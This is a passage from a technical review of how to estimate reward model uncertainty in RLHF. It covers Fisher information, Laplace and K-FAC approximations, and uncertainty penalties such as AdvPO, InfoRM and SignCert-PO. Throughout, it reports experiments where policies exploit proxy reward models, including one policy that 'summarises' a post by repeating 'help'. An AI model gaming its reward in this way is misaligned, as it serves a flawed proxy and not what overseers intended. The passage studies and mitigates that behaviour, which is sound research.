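The overall size of the eigenvalues is just as arbitrary. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that rescaling all the parameters together can give the trace of the curvature matrix any positive value without changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. A rule such as "treat eigenvalues below 10 as dangerous" therefore has no fixed meaning.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) objects that the gradient also depends on the parameterisation, so the same argument would discredit gradient descent, which plainly works. This is a fair defence of using curvature to speed up training, but it doesn't justify reading the eigenvectors of F as a list of what people's choices left undetermined, because reparameterising the reward model changes that list without changing the rewards the model assigns.

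Rescaling a reward model's parameters changes the variance of a predicted gain unless the ridge term changes too. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that rescaling the parameters requires rescaling the regularisation, or the model changes. Suppose the length unit's output is 20 times smaller than in the original network, so that the information about its weight is 0.005 and the policy's shift is 0.25. With λ = 1 in both networks, the standard deviation of the gain drops from 2.9 to 0.29, and the harmful shift looks safe. Training with the same λ would also have shrunk the length weight almost to zero, so the danger is greatest when developers add the ridge term only after training, to make the matrix invertible.

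### Flat directions that change nothing

Now let both layers be trainable. Length passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so a length difference of ℓ adds abℓ to the reward difference. If the comparisons carry 200 units of information about the product ab, then

F = 200 × [[b², ab], [ab, a²]].

At a = b = 1 the eigenvalues are 400 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising a and lowering b by the same amount, which leaves the product ab unchanged to first order. This holds for every response, including those nobody has compared, so a policy has nothing to exploit in that direction.

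Large networks have many flat directions. *Flatness is a False Friend* cites several experiments that found a large share of curvature eigenvalues at or near zero. A reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 74,508 comparisons, has a Fisher matrix of rank at most 74,508, so the data give no information about more than 99.999 per cent of directions. Some of these directions are trade-offs like the one between a and b. Others have the same eigenvalue of zero but would change the rewards of responses unlike any in the data, and those are the ones that matter for over-optimisation.

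To separate harmless low-information directions from dangerous ones, a researcher can again compare F with S, here the covariance of the reward gradients among responses the policy might produce. The quantity vᵀSv is zero for a harmless direction v and positive for a dangerous one. Without this check, finding that most of a policy's drift lies in low-information directions would mean very little, because a shift in a random direction of parameter space would have over 99.999 per cent of its squared length there.

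### What researchers compute instead

For a reward model with 9 billion parameters, the Fisher information matrix F has about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries and would fill more than 300 million terabytes. The substitute that needs the least computation covers only the final linear layer. With 4,096 features, that matrix has about 17 million entries and fits easily in memory. This approximation treats the rest of the network as known exactly, even when it was trained on the same comparisons.

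A second option is to use low-rank adapters (LoRA). These freeze a weight matrix and train a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 parameters instead of 17 million. *RewardUQ* notes that researchers typically apply the Laplace approximation to the linear head or to such an adapter. An adapter lets the features change, so it can represent some of the uncertainty about them, but only for corrections that BA can express. It also brings back the trade-off between a and b, since doubling B and halving A does not change the reward.

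Kronecker factoring (K-FAC) approximates F one layer at a time. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient at its output. K-FAC replaces an average of products by a product of averages:

F for the layer ≈ average(xxᵀ) ⊗ average(δδᵀ),

where ⊗ builds one large matrix from two small ones. For the same square layer, this means storing two matrices of 17 million entries instead of one with nearly 3 × 10¹⁴. The price is that K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and any tendency for large inputs to go with small gradients.

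K-FAC has a further problem with comparisons that it does not have with ordinary classification. Suppose both responses in a pair contain a token with input 1, and the gradient of the reward difference at the layer's output is +1 in the preferred response and −1 in the other. The two contributions to the weight's gradient cancel, so the pair carries no information about that weight. But both K-FAC factors are 1, because squaring removes the sign. A factored matrix built token by token can therefore overstate the data's information about something the two responses share, much as a matrix of raw embeddings does.

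### True and empirical Fisher

Many machine-learning papers use another substitute, the "empirical Fisher", and some call it just "the Fisher". It replaces the weight p(1 − p) in F with (c − p)², using the outcome c in the data instead of averaging over possible outcomes under the model's predicted probabilities.

| Probability the model gave to the observed choice | True weight | Empirical weight |
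|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

If the model predicts a choice with probability 0.95 and people make it 95 times in 100, the true and empirical sums are both exactly 4.75. The five times people chose otherwise account for nearly all of the empirical sum. Suppose instead that a large network has memorised its training labels and gives 0.95 to every observed choice, including those five. The true sum is still 4.75, but the empirical sum falls to 0.25, and the standard deviations computed from it are more than four times too large.

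Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher and the true Fisher converge at the best fit only if the model is correctly specified and there is enough data for its size. They consider both conditions unlikely in deep learning, where a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly and drive the empirical Fisher towards zero. High predictive accuracy does not guarantee that the two matrices are close either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong for misspecified models that classified at least 85 per cent of cases correctly, but close to the true Fisher for a well-specified model that classified 73 per cent correctly.

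The empirical Fisher is useful as an estimate of the variance of the score, which is the middle term V in the sandwich formula. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls it "considerably less useful" than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. Reward modellers have little reason to use it, because one label sampled from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation, as Kunstner and colleagues observe. With only two possible outcomes, even the sampling is unnecessary, because p(1 − p) is exact.

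### Distinctions the features have erased

No choice of weights can correct a last-layer matrix if the features have lost the relevant information. Suppose one answer cites a real source and another an invented one, and the body of the network maps both to the same feature vector. The difference u between their feature vectors is zero, so the computed uncertainty uᵀH⁻¹u is zero for any data and any λ, even though the reward model cannot distinguish the two answers.

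Such a model scores the two answers equally, but a policy may still drift towards invented sources if they come with something the model rewards, such as specific detail. The gold reward would then fall with no sign of this in the last-layer matrix.

Partial erasure is probably more common. If the network's body shrinks the distinction to a hundredth of its former size and no comparison tests it, the standard deviation with λ = 1 is 0.01 instead of 1. The ridge term therefore makes it look certain that the distinction doesn't matter, when the network has only shrunk it.

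Some evidence suggests that reward models compress their features heavily. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the effective rank of the final hidden states in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to one, and it roughly counts the directions the hidden states use. It was 23 on the training data, out of thousands of possible directions, and 34 on responses from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. A version trained with extra regularisation had an effective rank of about 33.5 on both, so the difference between the two datasets alone can't explain the gap in the first model.

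A direction with a small singular value adds little to the effective rank but may still separate good answers from bad, so these figures don't show that anything vanished completely. The higher effective rank on unseen responses could even help a last-layer method, which should assign high uncertainty to responses that spread into directions the training data hardly used.

### When the quadratic approximation fails

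The Laplace approximation relies on the log-likelihood being roughly quadratic near the fitted parameters, which can fail badly where the model's structure makes F singular. Suppose the length weight is again the product ab across two layers, and the comparisons alone would put it at 0.4 with 2 units of information, as in the running example. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1 on each of a and b, the best fit is a = b = 0, because a small product raises the log-likelihood by less than it raises the penalty.

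At that point the gradient of the reward is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. Both are zero, so F is zero too. The usual formula, which combines the gradient with the inverse curvature, therefore gives the length weight a standard deviation of 0. Drawing a and b from the approximating Gaussian and multiplying them gives 1, and integrating over the actual posterior gives about 0.45. For a policy that lengthens its answers by 5 units, the corresponding standard deviations of the change in reward are 0, 5 and about 2.2.

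In two dimensions, numerical integration settles the matter. In 9 billion, the alternative is to sample. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, do this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on the Skywork comparisons. Starting from the fitted parameters w*, they run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, which wanders through nearby parameters w with probability proportional to

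exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here L is the average loss on the comparisons, nβ sets how strongly a poor fit counts against a sample, and γ keeps the samples close to w*.

They calculate susceptibilities from these samples. The susceptibility of a quantity φ to a training pair is minus the covariance, across samples, between φ and the loss on that pair relative to the average loss. Suppose φ is the loss on a benchmark. If the parameters that fit a pair well also do well on the benchmark, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative, so giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. If the posterior were Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹ and the losses were linear nearby, the covariance between φ and the pair's loss ℓ would be ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ. This is the classical influence function, so the method reduces to a matrix calculation wherever the quadratic approximation holds.

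Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to remove stylistic bias. RM-Bench sorts its comparisons by style. In the Easy ones the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. They solved for the smallest reweighting of the training pairs that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrained. About 5 per cent of pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the labels. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, making fifteen losses in all.

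| Accuracy (per cent) | Original data | Three target losses | Fifteen target losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The first version of the reweighting lowered Easy accuracy by 44 points on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. The reweighting had treated these pairs as evidence of a bias towards length. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and preserved the improvement on Hard comparisons. Reweighting by length alone did far worse than reweighting by susceptibilities, so the susceptibilities captured more than length.

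The weights also raised Hard accuracy on other models without new sampling, by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Because the weights transfer within a model family, they probably reflect something about the data, and not only the geometry around one set of parameters.

This is good evidence that the local posterior contains usable information about how a reward model generalises. It is weaker evidence against the matrix F, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same reweighting would have done worse with a quadratic approximation based on a curvature matrix. They also trained no policies, used RM-Bench for both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The correction depended on a benchmark that identified the bias in advance, and sampling from the comparisons alone could not have identified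 it.

The sampler also has something like a ridge term, γ, which Wang and colleagues set to 50,000, with nβ at 300. In any direction where the average loss has curvature below about 167, γ constrains the samples more than the comparisons do. They took 400 draws, so even if the draws were independent, an estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05. Sampling took around 2,000 hours on B200 chips, and they acknowledge that theory gives little assurance that the draws closely follow the intended distribution.

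### How well the cheap methods do

Most researchers will use a method that needs less compute, and *RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tests four, each of which estimates a response's reward and the uncertainty in that reward.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Trained part |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | Spread of 20 two-layer networks | Heads only |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16 | All layers, through the adapters |
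| Dropout | Spread over 20 random masks in a model trained by DPO | The language model |
| Bayesian linear head | Inverse of the unweighted matrix plus a ridge term | Linear head only |

The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (about 273,000). The base models were Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The latter are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. *RewardUQ* ran adapter ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because they take a lot of compute. It tested everything on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

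To rank the methods, they count a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions (F is not the Fisher matrix here), and let CT and CF be the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

For example, suppose a method makes 80 correct predictions, 40 of them confident, and 20 incorrect predictions, 2 of them confident. Its score is 40/84 − 2/36, or 0.42. The score increases with confident correct predictions, decreases with confident incorrect ones, and also increases somewhat with accuracy.

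The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, though the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use Fisher information in practice, because the linear head's matrix of unweighted difference features is closer to F than anything the other three methods use.

The starting model mattered at least as much as the method. With the Skywork models, the two methods that rely on frozen features did well. With the general Qwen 3 models, they fell behind adapter ensembles and dropout, which can change the features. This would be expected if a last-layer matrix is only as good as the distinctions that reach the last layer. The matrix is also harder to interpret with the Skywork models, because their features already reflect 26 million comparisons, while the matrix counts only the tens or hundreds of thousands used to fit the new head.

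*RewardUQ* reports that the predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, with average errors typically below 0.10, and that violations of the probability bounds typically averaged below 0.04. Low violations are easy to achieve because the measure penalises a bound only when the true frequency falls outside it, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly. The intervals also extended 2 standard deviations either side of the estimate for the small-head ensemble and dropout, but only 0.5 for the linear head. If the linear head's standard deviations were correct and its errors Gaussian, its intervals would contain the true value only 38 per cent of the time, so its uncertainties are better read as a ranking than as real standard deviations.

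*RewardUQ* trained no policies, on the grounds that the results of reinforcement learning would have depended on many things besides the quality of the uncertainty estimates. RewardBench responses were not written to score highly on any of these reward models, so a method that identifies doubtful predictions on them might still fail on responses that a policy has found by optimising the reward.

### Uncertainty or size

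Hong and colleagues propose a quite different cause of over-optimisation, which has to do with the length of the feature vector. With a linear head, the reward is

r = ‖θ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖θ‖ and ‖φ‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the weight and feature vectors and ψ is the angle between them. In their reward models the norm of the weights stayed near 1 throughout training. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens, so training widened it mainly through the features. Their norms grew more dispersed, and their range shifted when the prompts or the models writing the responses were new. Hong and colleagues argue that this dispersion drives over-optimisation, by which they mean that the reward model gains accuracy on familiar comparisons while its accuracy on unfamiliar ones stalls or falls.

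One remedy adds the square of the average reward in each training batch to the loss. In tests, it reduced the dispersion and brought the reward model closer to a gold model on new prompts and new kinds of response. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against the ordinary reward model, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training, but it kept rising with the regularised model. In a larger test without a gold model, the strongest regularisation raised accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent and overall accuracy barely changed.

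The improvement is better established than its proposed cause. A loss that pushed rewards further apart made accuracy worse, as the hypothesis predicts. But a loss that divided out the size of the rewards did worse than the ordinary one in every test, so size evidently carries some useful information. The remedy also doesn't penalise norms directly. Hong and colleagues describe its gradient as proportional to each response's own reward, but differentiating their formula makes it proportional to the batch's average reward, which is the same for every response. A batch with rewards of +10 and −10 therefore incurs no penalty. We still need a better explanation of why the remedy reduces dispersion.

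The finding still gives reason to question uncertainty computed from features. The computed uncertainty, √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), doubles when the feature vector φ doubles, and so does the reward. If optimisation leads a policy to responses with large feature vectors, the uncertainty will rise along with the proxy reward, even if the comparisons covered those directions thoroughly. Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward may not help much. Suppose two responses have feature vectors that point in the same direction but differ in size, with rewards of 2 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. After subtracting one standard deviation, they score 1 and 2, so the response with the larger vector still ranks higher. The order reverses only if the penalty exceeds two standard deviations.

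Some of this dependence on size is legitimate, because in a linear model an error in a weight changes the predicted reward twice as much when the feature is twice as large. The dependence is misleading if the norm mainly reflects how far training has inflated the features. Hong and colleagues measured no uncertainties, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by comparing responses with equal norms, or by checking whether the matrix predicts the reward model's errors better than the norm alone does.

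## Whether uncertainty rises with exploitation, and whether penalising it helps

If policies exploit aspects of the reward that the comparisons don't determine, a reward model's uncertainty should grow as the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward widens. Optimising the proxy minus this uncertainty should then lead to a higher gold reward. Researchers have tested both predictions on language models, but most of these tests did not use the Fisher information, F.

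### Uncertainty over a training run

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, recorded uncertainty throughout PPO training. For a response with last-layer features φ, their measure is

b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M = λI + Σ φφᵀ.

The sum runs over every preferred and rejected response in the preference data, so M is built from raw embeddings. The measure increases as a response becomes less similar to those in the data.

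They derive it from a theorem that bounds the error in a predicted reward by this quantity plus a constant. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, whose features hardly change during training, and the constant bounds any error the features still contribute. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare responses, but the actual error from the features can differ greatly between two responses that share the same bound.

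A more serious problem is that M treats the data as informative about features that never differ within a pair. The proof borrows a step from bandit theory, where a learner picks one option at a time and observes a noisy reward for it. Each of those observations depends on one set of features, whereas a comparison depends on the difference between two. Differentiating the likelihood equation in the proof gives a weighted sum of difference features, as in F, and not M. M can still show how unfamiliar a response is, but the theorem doesn't establish that it measures what the comparisons determine.

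The experiment used gold reward models with 13 billion parameters, and proxy reward models and policies with 7 billion. The two tasks were dialogue, from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset, and summarising Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset. Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 30 per cent of the pairs at random, then ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to make over-optimisation as severe as possible. Every 10 steps they scored the policy's responses with both reward models and computed the uncertainty.

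On both tasks, the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, whose combined size was chosen to match the single model's, tracked the gap less closely. On TL;DR, the disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples, and gave it 2,000 of the compared responses. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards were still close together. They took this as a reason to prefer their own measure. The result also shows that uncertainty can rise because the policy has moved, before any over-optimisation has begun.

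### Why the correlation is weak evidence

The policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the number of steps and the uncertainty all tend to increase during training. Anything else that increases during training will therefore correlate with uncertainty, including error not caused by a shortage of comparisons.

Suppose the comparisons are n = 10,000 pairs of independent draws from the reference policy, with small reward differences. The standard deviation of the predicted gain is then 2√(D/n), where D is the divergence from the reference policy. Suppose also that the raters overvalue one feature by 0.5, and that this feature has variance 1 and the policy moves only along it.

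| Divergence (nats) | Policy shift | Overestimate due to raters' bias | Standard deviation of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 3.54 | 0.10 |

The overestimate and the uncertainty are perfectly correlated, but the overestimate is always 35 times the standard deviation. A researcher who knew the scale of the uncertainty would see that sampling error could not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues treat b as a setting to tune, so their measure has no known scale and their experiment doesn't allow this check.

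A better test is to hold the policy fixed and check whether its more uncertain responses have larger errors. Miao and colleagues come close to this with InfoRM, their reward model with a compressed representation. Responses that GPT-4 marked as reward hacking were much further from the reference responses, by Mahalanobis distance, than normal responses were. Both sets came from the same policy, so training time can't explain the difference.

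The labels are less convincing. GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and verbose or repetitive text. These faults mostly make a response unlike an ordinary one, which the distance also measures. Without a gold reward, the experiment can't show that the reward model overrated the outlying responses more than the others.

To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues measure the share of responses whose distance exceeds a threshold that fewer than 1 in 100 reference responses should exceed. With a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not. So, at least in this representation, the direction of a response's departure from the reference responses provided information beyond the size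 of that departure.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

Many penalties start from an ensemble of reward models. Coste and colleagues proposed three rules for using one: take the average score, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of a single effective reward,

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

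where the expectation runs over the members' scores for a response. When τ is very large this is the average, and when τ is very small it is the lowest score. For Gaussian scores it reduces to the variance penalty already described.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| τ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
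|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.6 |

With τ = 0.1, the Gaussian formula scores the response at −6.6, far below the lowest score it actually received, −1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be too pessimistic in this way. They still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores provide too little information about the rest of the distribution.

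A handful of models also gives a poor estimate of the variance. For Gaussian scores from K models, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 per cent for five models and 100 per cent for three. A penalty based on three models will therefore often be several times too large or too small for a particular response. Averaging over many responses may not remove the error, because the same three models score all of them.

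The derivation also does not show whether the spread among models reflects their real errors. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the penalty is useful only if the variance is well calibrated. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members of an ensemble can share a mistake, in which case the variance is low where the penalty is needed.

### Penalties at equal divergence

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used a matrix much closer to F. They fine-tuned a reward model with low-rank adapters and applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. They treated the reward as linear in those weights near the fitted values, which makes the curvature of the preference likelihood equal to F. The variance of a response's reward is then gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that reward with respect to the adapter weights.

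The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy only 70 million, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as gold. Each training pair consisted of two responses from the initial policy. For the test, they sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. After sorting the N responses to a prompt by proxy score, the chance that the i-th from the bottom is the best of n random picks is

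C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these chances gives the expected gold reward for every n up to 12,500, without fresh samples for each n.

Best-of-n makes it easy to control for divergence because the usual formula for its divergence depends only on n. An uncertainty penalty changes which response is selected but not the nominal divergence, which is 8.4 nats at n = 12,500.

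The gold reward of responses chosen by the ordinary reward model eventually declined, and subtracting the uncertainty gave considerably better results. The penalty changed proxy scores most at high divergence, where over-optimisation was worst. An ensemble also did much better than a single reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. Yang and colleagues mention a gain in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but they report results only for best-of-n.

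They tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation and a multiple of the variance. Both worked, and the variance was perhaps slightly better. One possible reason is that they computed the uncertainty of a single response's reward instead of a reward difference. Harmless uncertainty shared by every response can then make the standard deviations nearly equal, as with 10.6 and 10.0 earlier. The corresponding variances, 112.5 and 100, still differ by the full 12.5. The shared part therefore doesn't affect the ranking within a prompt when a multiple of the variance is subtracted, as long as that part is uncorrelated with the rest.

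This is the best evidence so far that curvature of the preference likelihood can identify responses a reward model overrates, but it comes from only one small reward model. Yang and colleagues also didn't try replacing the matrix with something simpler, such as the length of the gradient g, which would have shown whether the gradient's direction mattered or only its size.

### The worst case for a whole policy

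Zhang and colleagues built AdvPO on their raw-embedding matrix. It looks for the policy with the best result under the worst plausible weights:

max over π of min over θ of [average θᵀφ under π − average θᵀφ of reference responses] − τ · KL,

where θ ranges over an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, with M in place of F and b in place of κ. The reference responses here are good answers to the same prompts, in practice the preferred ones from the dataset. If u is the difference in average features between the policy's responses and these answers, the worst-case gain is again the proxy gain minus a penalty, here b√(uᵀM⁻¹u). For a single response with features φ, the deduction is b φᵀM⁻¹u / √(uᵀM⁻¹u). A response that goes further in the direction the whole policy is drifting loses more, and one that goes the other way can gain.

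Earlier methods penalised each response for its own uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues prove is at least as pessimistic as AdvPO. Suppose a policy makes half its responses 3 units longer and half 3 units shorter, and the weight on length has a standard deviation of 0.71. Each response then has an uncertainty of 2.1, so penalising them separately deducts 2.1 times b on average. AdvPO deducts nothing, because the average length hasn't changed and an error in the weight therefore can't affect the average reward.

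In the gold-model test, gold reward fell under ordinary PPO but not under AdvPO, and uncertainty stayed roughly stable under AdvPO. AdvPO also kept the policy much closer to its starting point. Neither method had a KL penalty, so adding a suitable one to PPO might have achieved the same.

They then trained reward models on real human preferences and used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for both PPO and AdvPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted.

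| AdvPO against | HH: win / tie / lose (per cent) | TL;DR: win / tie / lose (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| Separate penalty for each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Penalty from three 3B reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

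Much of AdvPO's large win over PPO on TL;DR came from the reference responses. When PPO had them too, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16. With 100 prompts, two equally good policies would differ by at least 16 points about 12 per cent of the time. Without reference responses, AdvPO lost to the full version by 57 points, as PPO did, which suggests (though it doesn't prove) that the penalty alone did little better than PPO. On HH, the lead over PPO was smaller, but with 200 prompts, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much only about 4 per cent of the time.

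The two methods also used different rules for choosing the final model. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is a poor choice if the proxy has been exploited. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not been rising continuously. Some of AdvPO's benefit may come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop, rather than from subtracting it from the reward.

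Another comparison supports the penalty better. Penalising each response separately, with the same matrix, beat PPO by 50 per cent to 30 on TL;DR and by 33.5 to 27 on HH. The uncertainty therefore seems to help somewhat on its own, but less than AdvPO's headline results imply.

Miao and colleagues penalise the distance from the reference responses in InfoRM's representation. With Llama 2 as the policy, InfoRM with the penalty won 39.2 per cent of comparisons against InfoRM without it and lost 16.3 per cent on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, but won only 28.2 per cent and lost 24.2 per cent on the helpfulness prompts. InfoRM without a penalty beat a standard reward model by 58.5 to 13.9 per cent on the helpfulness prompts, so most of the gain on those prompts came from the representation. The distance penalty beat a KL penalty by 57 to 13 per cent on helpfulness and 30 to 24.2 per cent on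 harmlessness. Both sides used InfoRM, so this is a fair comparison of the penalties, at least at the KL strength Miao and colleagues chose.

The alarm also did not go off under this penalty, but this is not independent evidence because the penalty directly reduces the distance that triggers the alarm.

### A penalty that uses no preference data

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces SignCert-PO, which needs neither the comparisons nor a second reward model. It works with a version of GRPO in which the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An error in the reward model does the most obvious damage when it flips the sign of an advantage.

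If A is a response's advantage, φ its features and φ̄ the group's average features, the smallest change in the reward model's final weights that would flip the sign has length

radius = |A| / ‖φ − φ̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1 and lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average. Their radii are 1 and 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.5. With ε = 0.25, the second multiplier is −0.25, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely. In practice, the method sets ε so that the advantages of a chosen fraction of each batch, typically between 10 and 50 per cent, change sign.

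The radius depends on Euclidean distance, so the method treats every direction in the weights as equally uncertain. An appendix works out the alternative. If the plausible weights form an ellipsoid set by H = F + λI instead of a ball, the radius becomes

z = |A| / √((φ − φ̄)ᵀH⁻¹(φ − φ̄)),

and under the Laplace approximation the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −z.

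The example of accuracy and length shows how much this could matter. Accuracy had a fitted weight of 1 and information of 200, while length had a fitted weight of 0.4 and information of 2. Suppose one response exceeds the group's average by 1 in accuracy and another exceeds it by 1 in length.

| Response | Advantage | Radius from ball | Radius from ellipsoid | Chance of wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
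| More accurate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14 | Practically zero |
| Longer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 29 per cent |

The true weight on length was −0.5, so the longer response has the wrong sign. Its radius is 2.5 times smaller than the other response's with the ball and 25 times smaller with the ellipsoid. This is very close to the experiment one would want for testing F, but the appendix derives the ellipsoid version without trying it.

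### SignCert-PO against AdvPO and ensembles

The experiments used the gold-and-proxy design. The figures are the percentage of responses that the gold model rated higher than a reference answer. For TL;DR, people wrote the reference answers.

| | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
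| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty in all four summarisation settings, but better in both AlpacaFarm instruction-following settings. The ensemble's models were smaller than the single reward model, but with Pythia 1B, an ensemble of full-sized models did no better than the small ones, scoring 5.9 per cent. In one sample, the policy trained with the ensemble penalty summarised a Reddit post about letting a girl down gently by repeating the word "help".

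AdvPO clearly helped in some settings and hurt in one. These runs used a new implementation because no public one was available, and the penalty strengths covered the range that Zhang and colleagues used for much larger models. The results for every method come from the setting with the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. Developers have no gold model for choosing settings, so all the methods might do worse in practice.

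Much of the advantage in the first column comes from avoiding a late collapse. The unpenalised policy peaked at 55.8 per cent during training but ended at 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. Stopping unpenalised training exactly at its peak would have given a policy better than AdvPO's final one and only slightly worse than SignCert-PO's.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking* does more than AdvPO's experiments to separate its penalty from the effect of KL. It tuned the KL coefficients of the unpenalised Pythia 1B and Qwen 1.5B runs over a range from 0 to 0.2. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the proxy agreed with the gold model more often under SignCert-PO than under ordinary training at every level of divergence. Agreement stayed at about 60 per cent under SignCert-PO but fell towards 50 per cent under ordinary training. Raising the KL coefficient limited how far the policy moved but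 never matched SignCert-PO's best gold reward. With a KL coefficient of only 0.001, both methods collapsed, so the penalty does not replace KL.

### If ignoring the comparisons works as well

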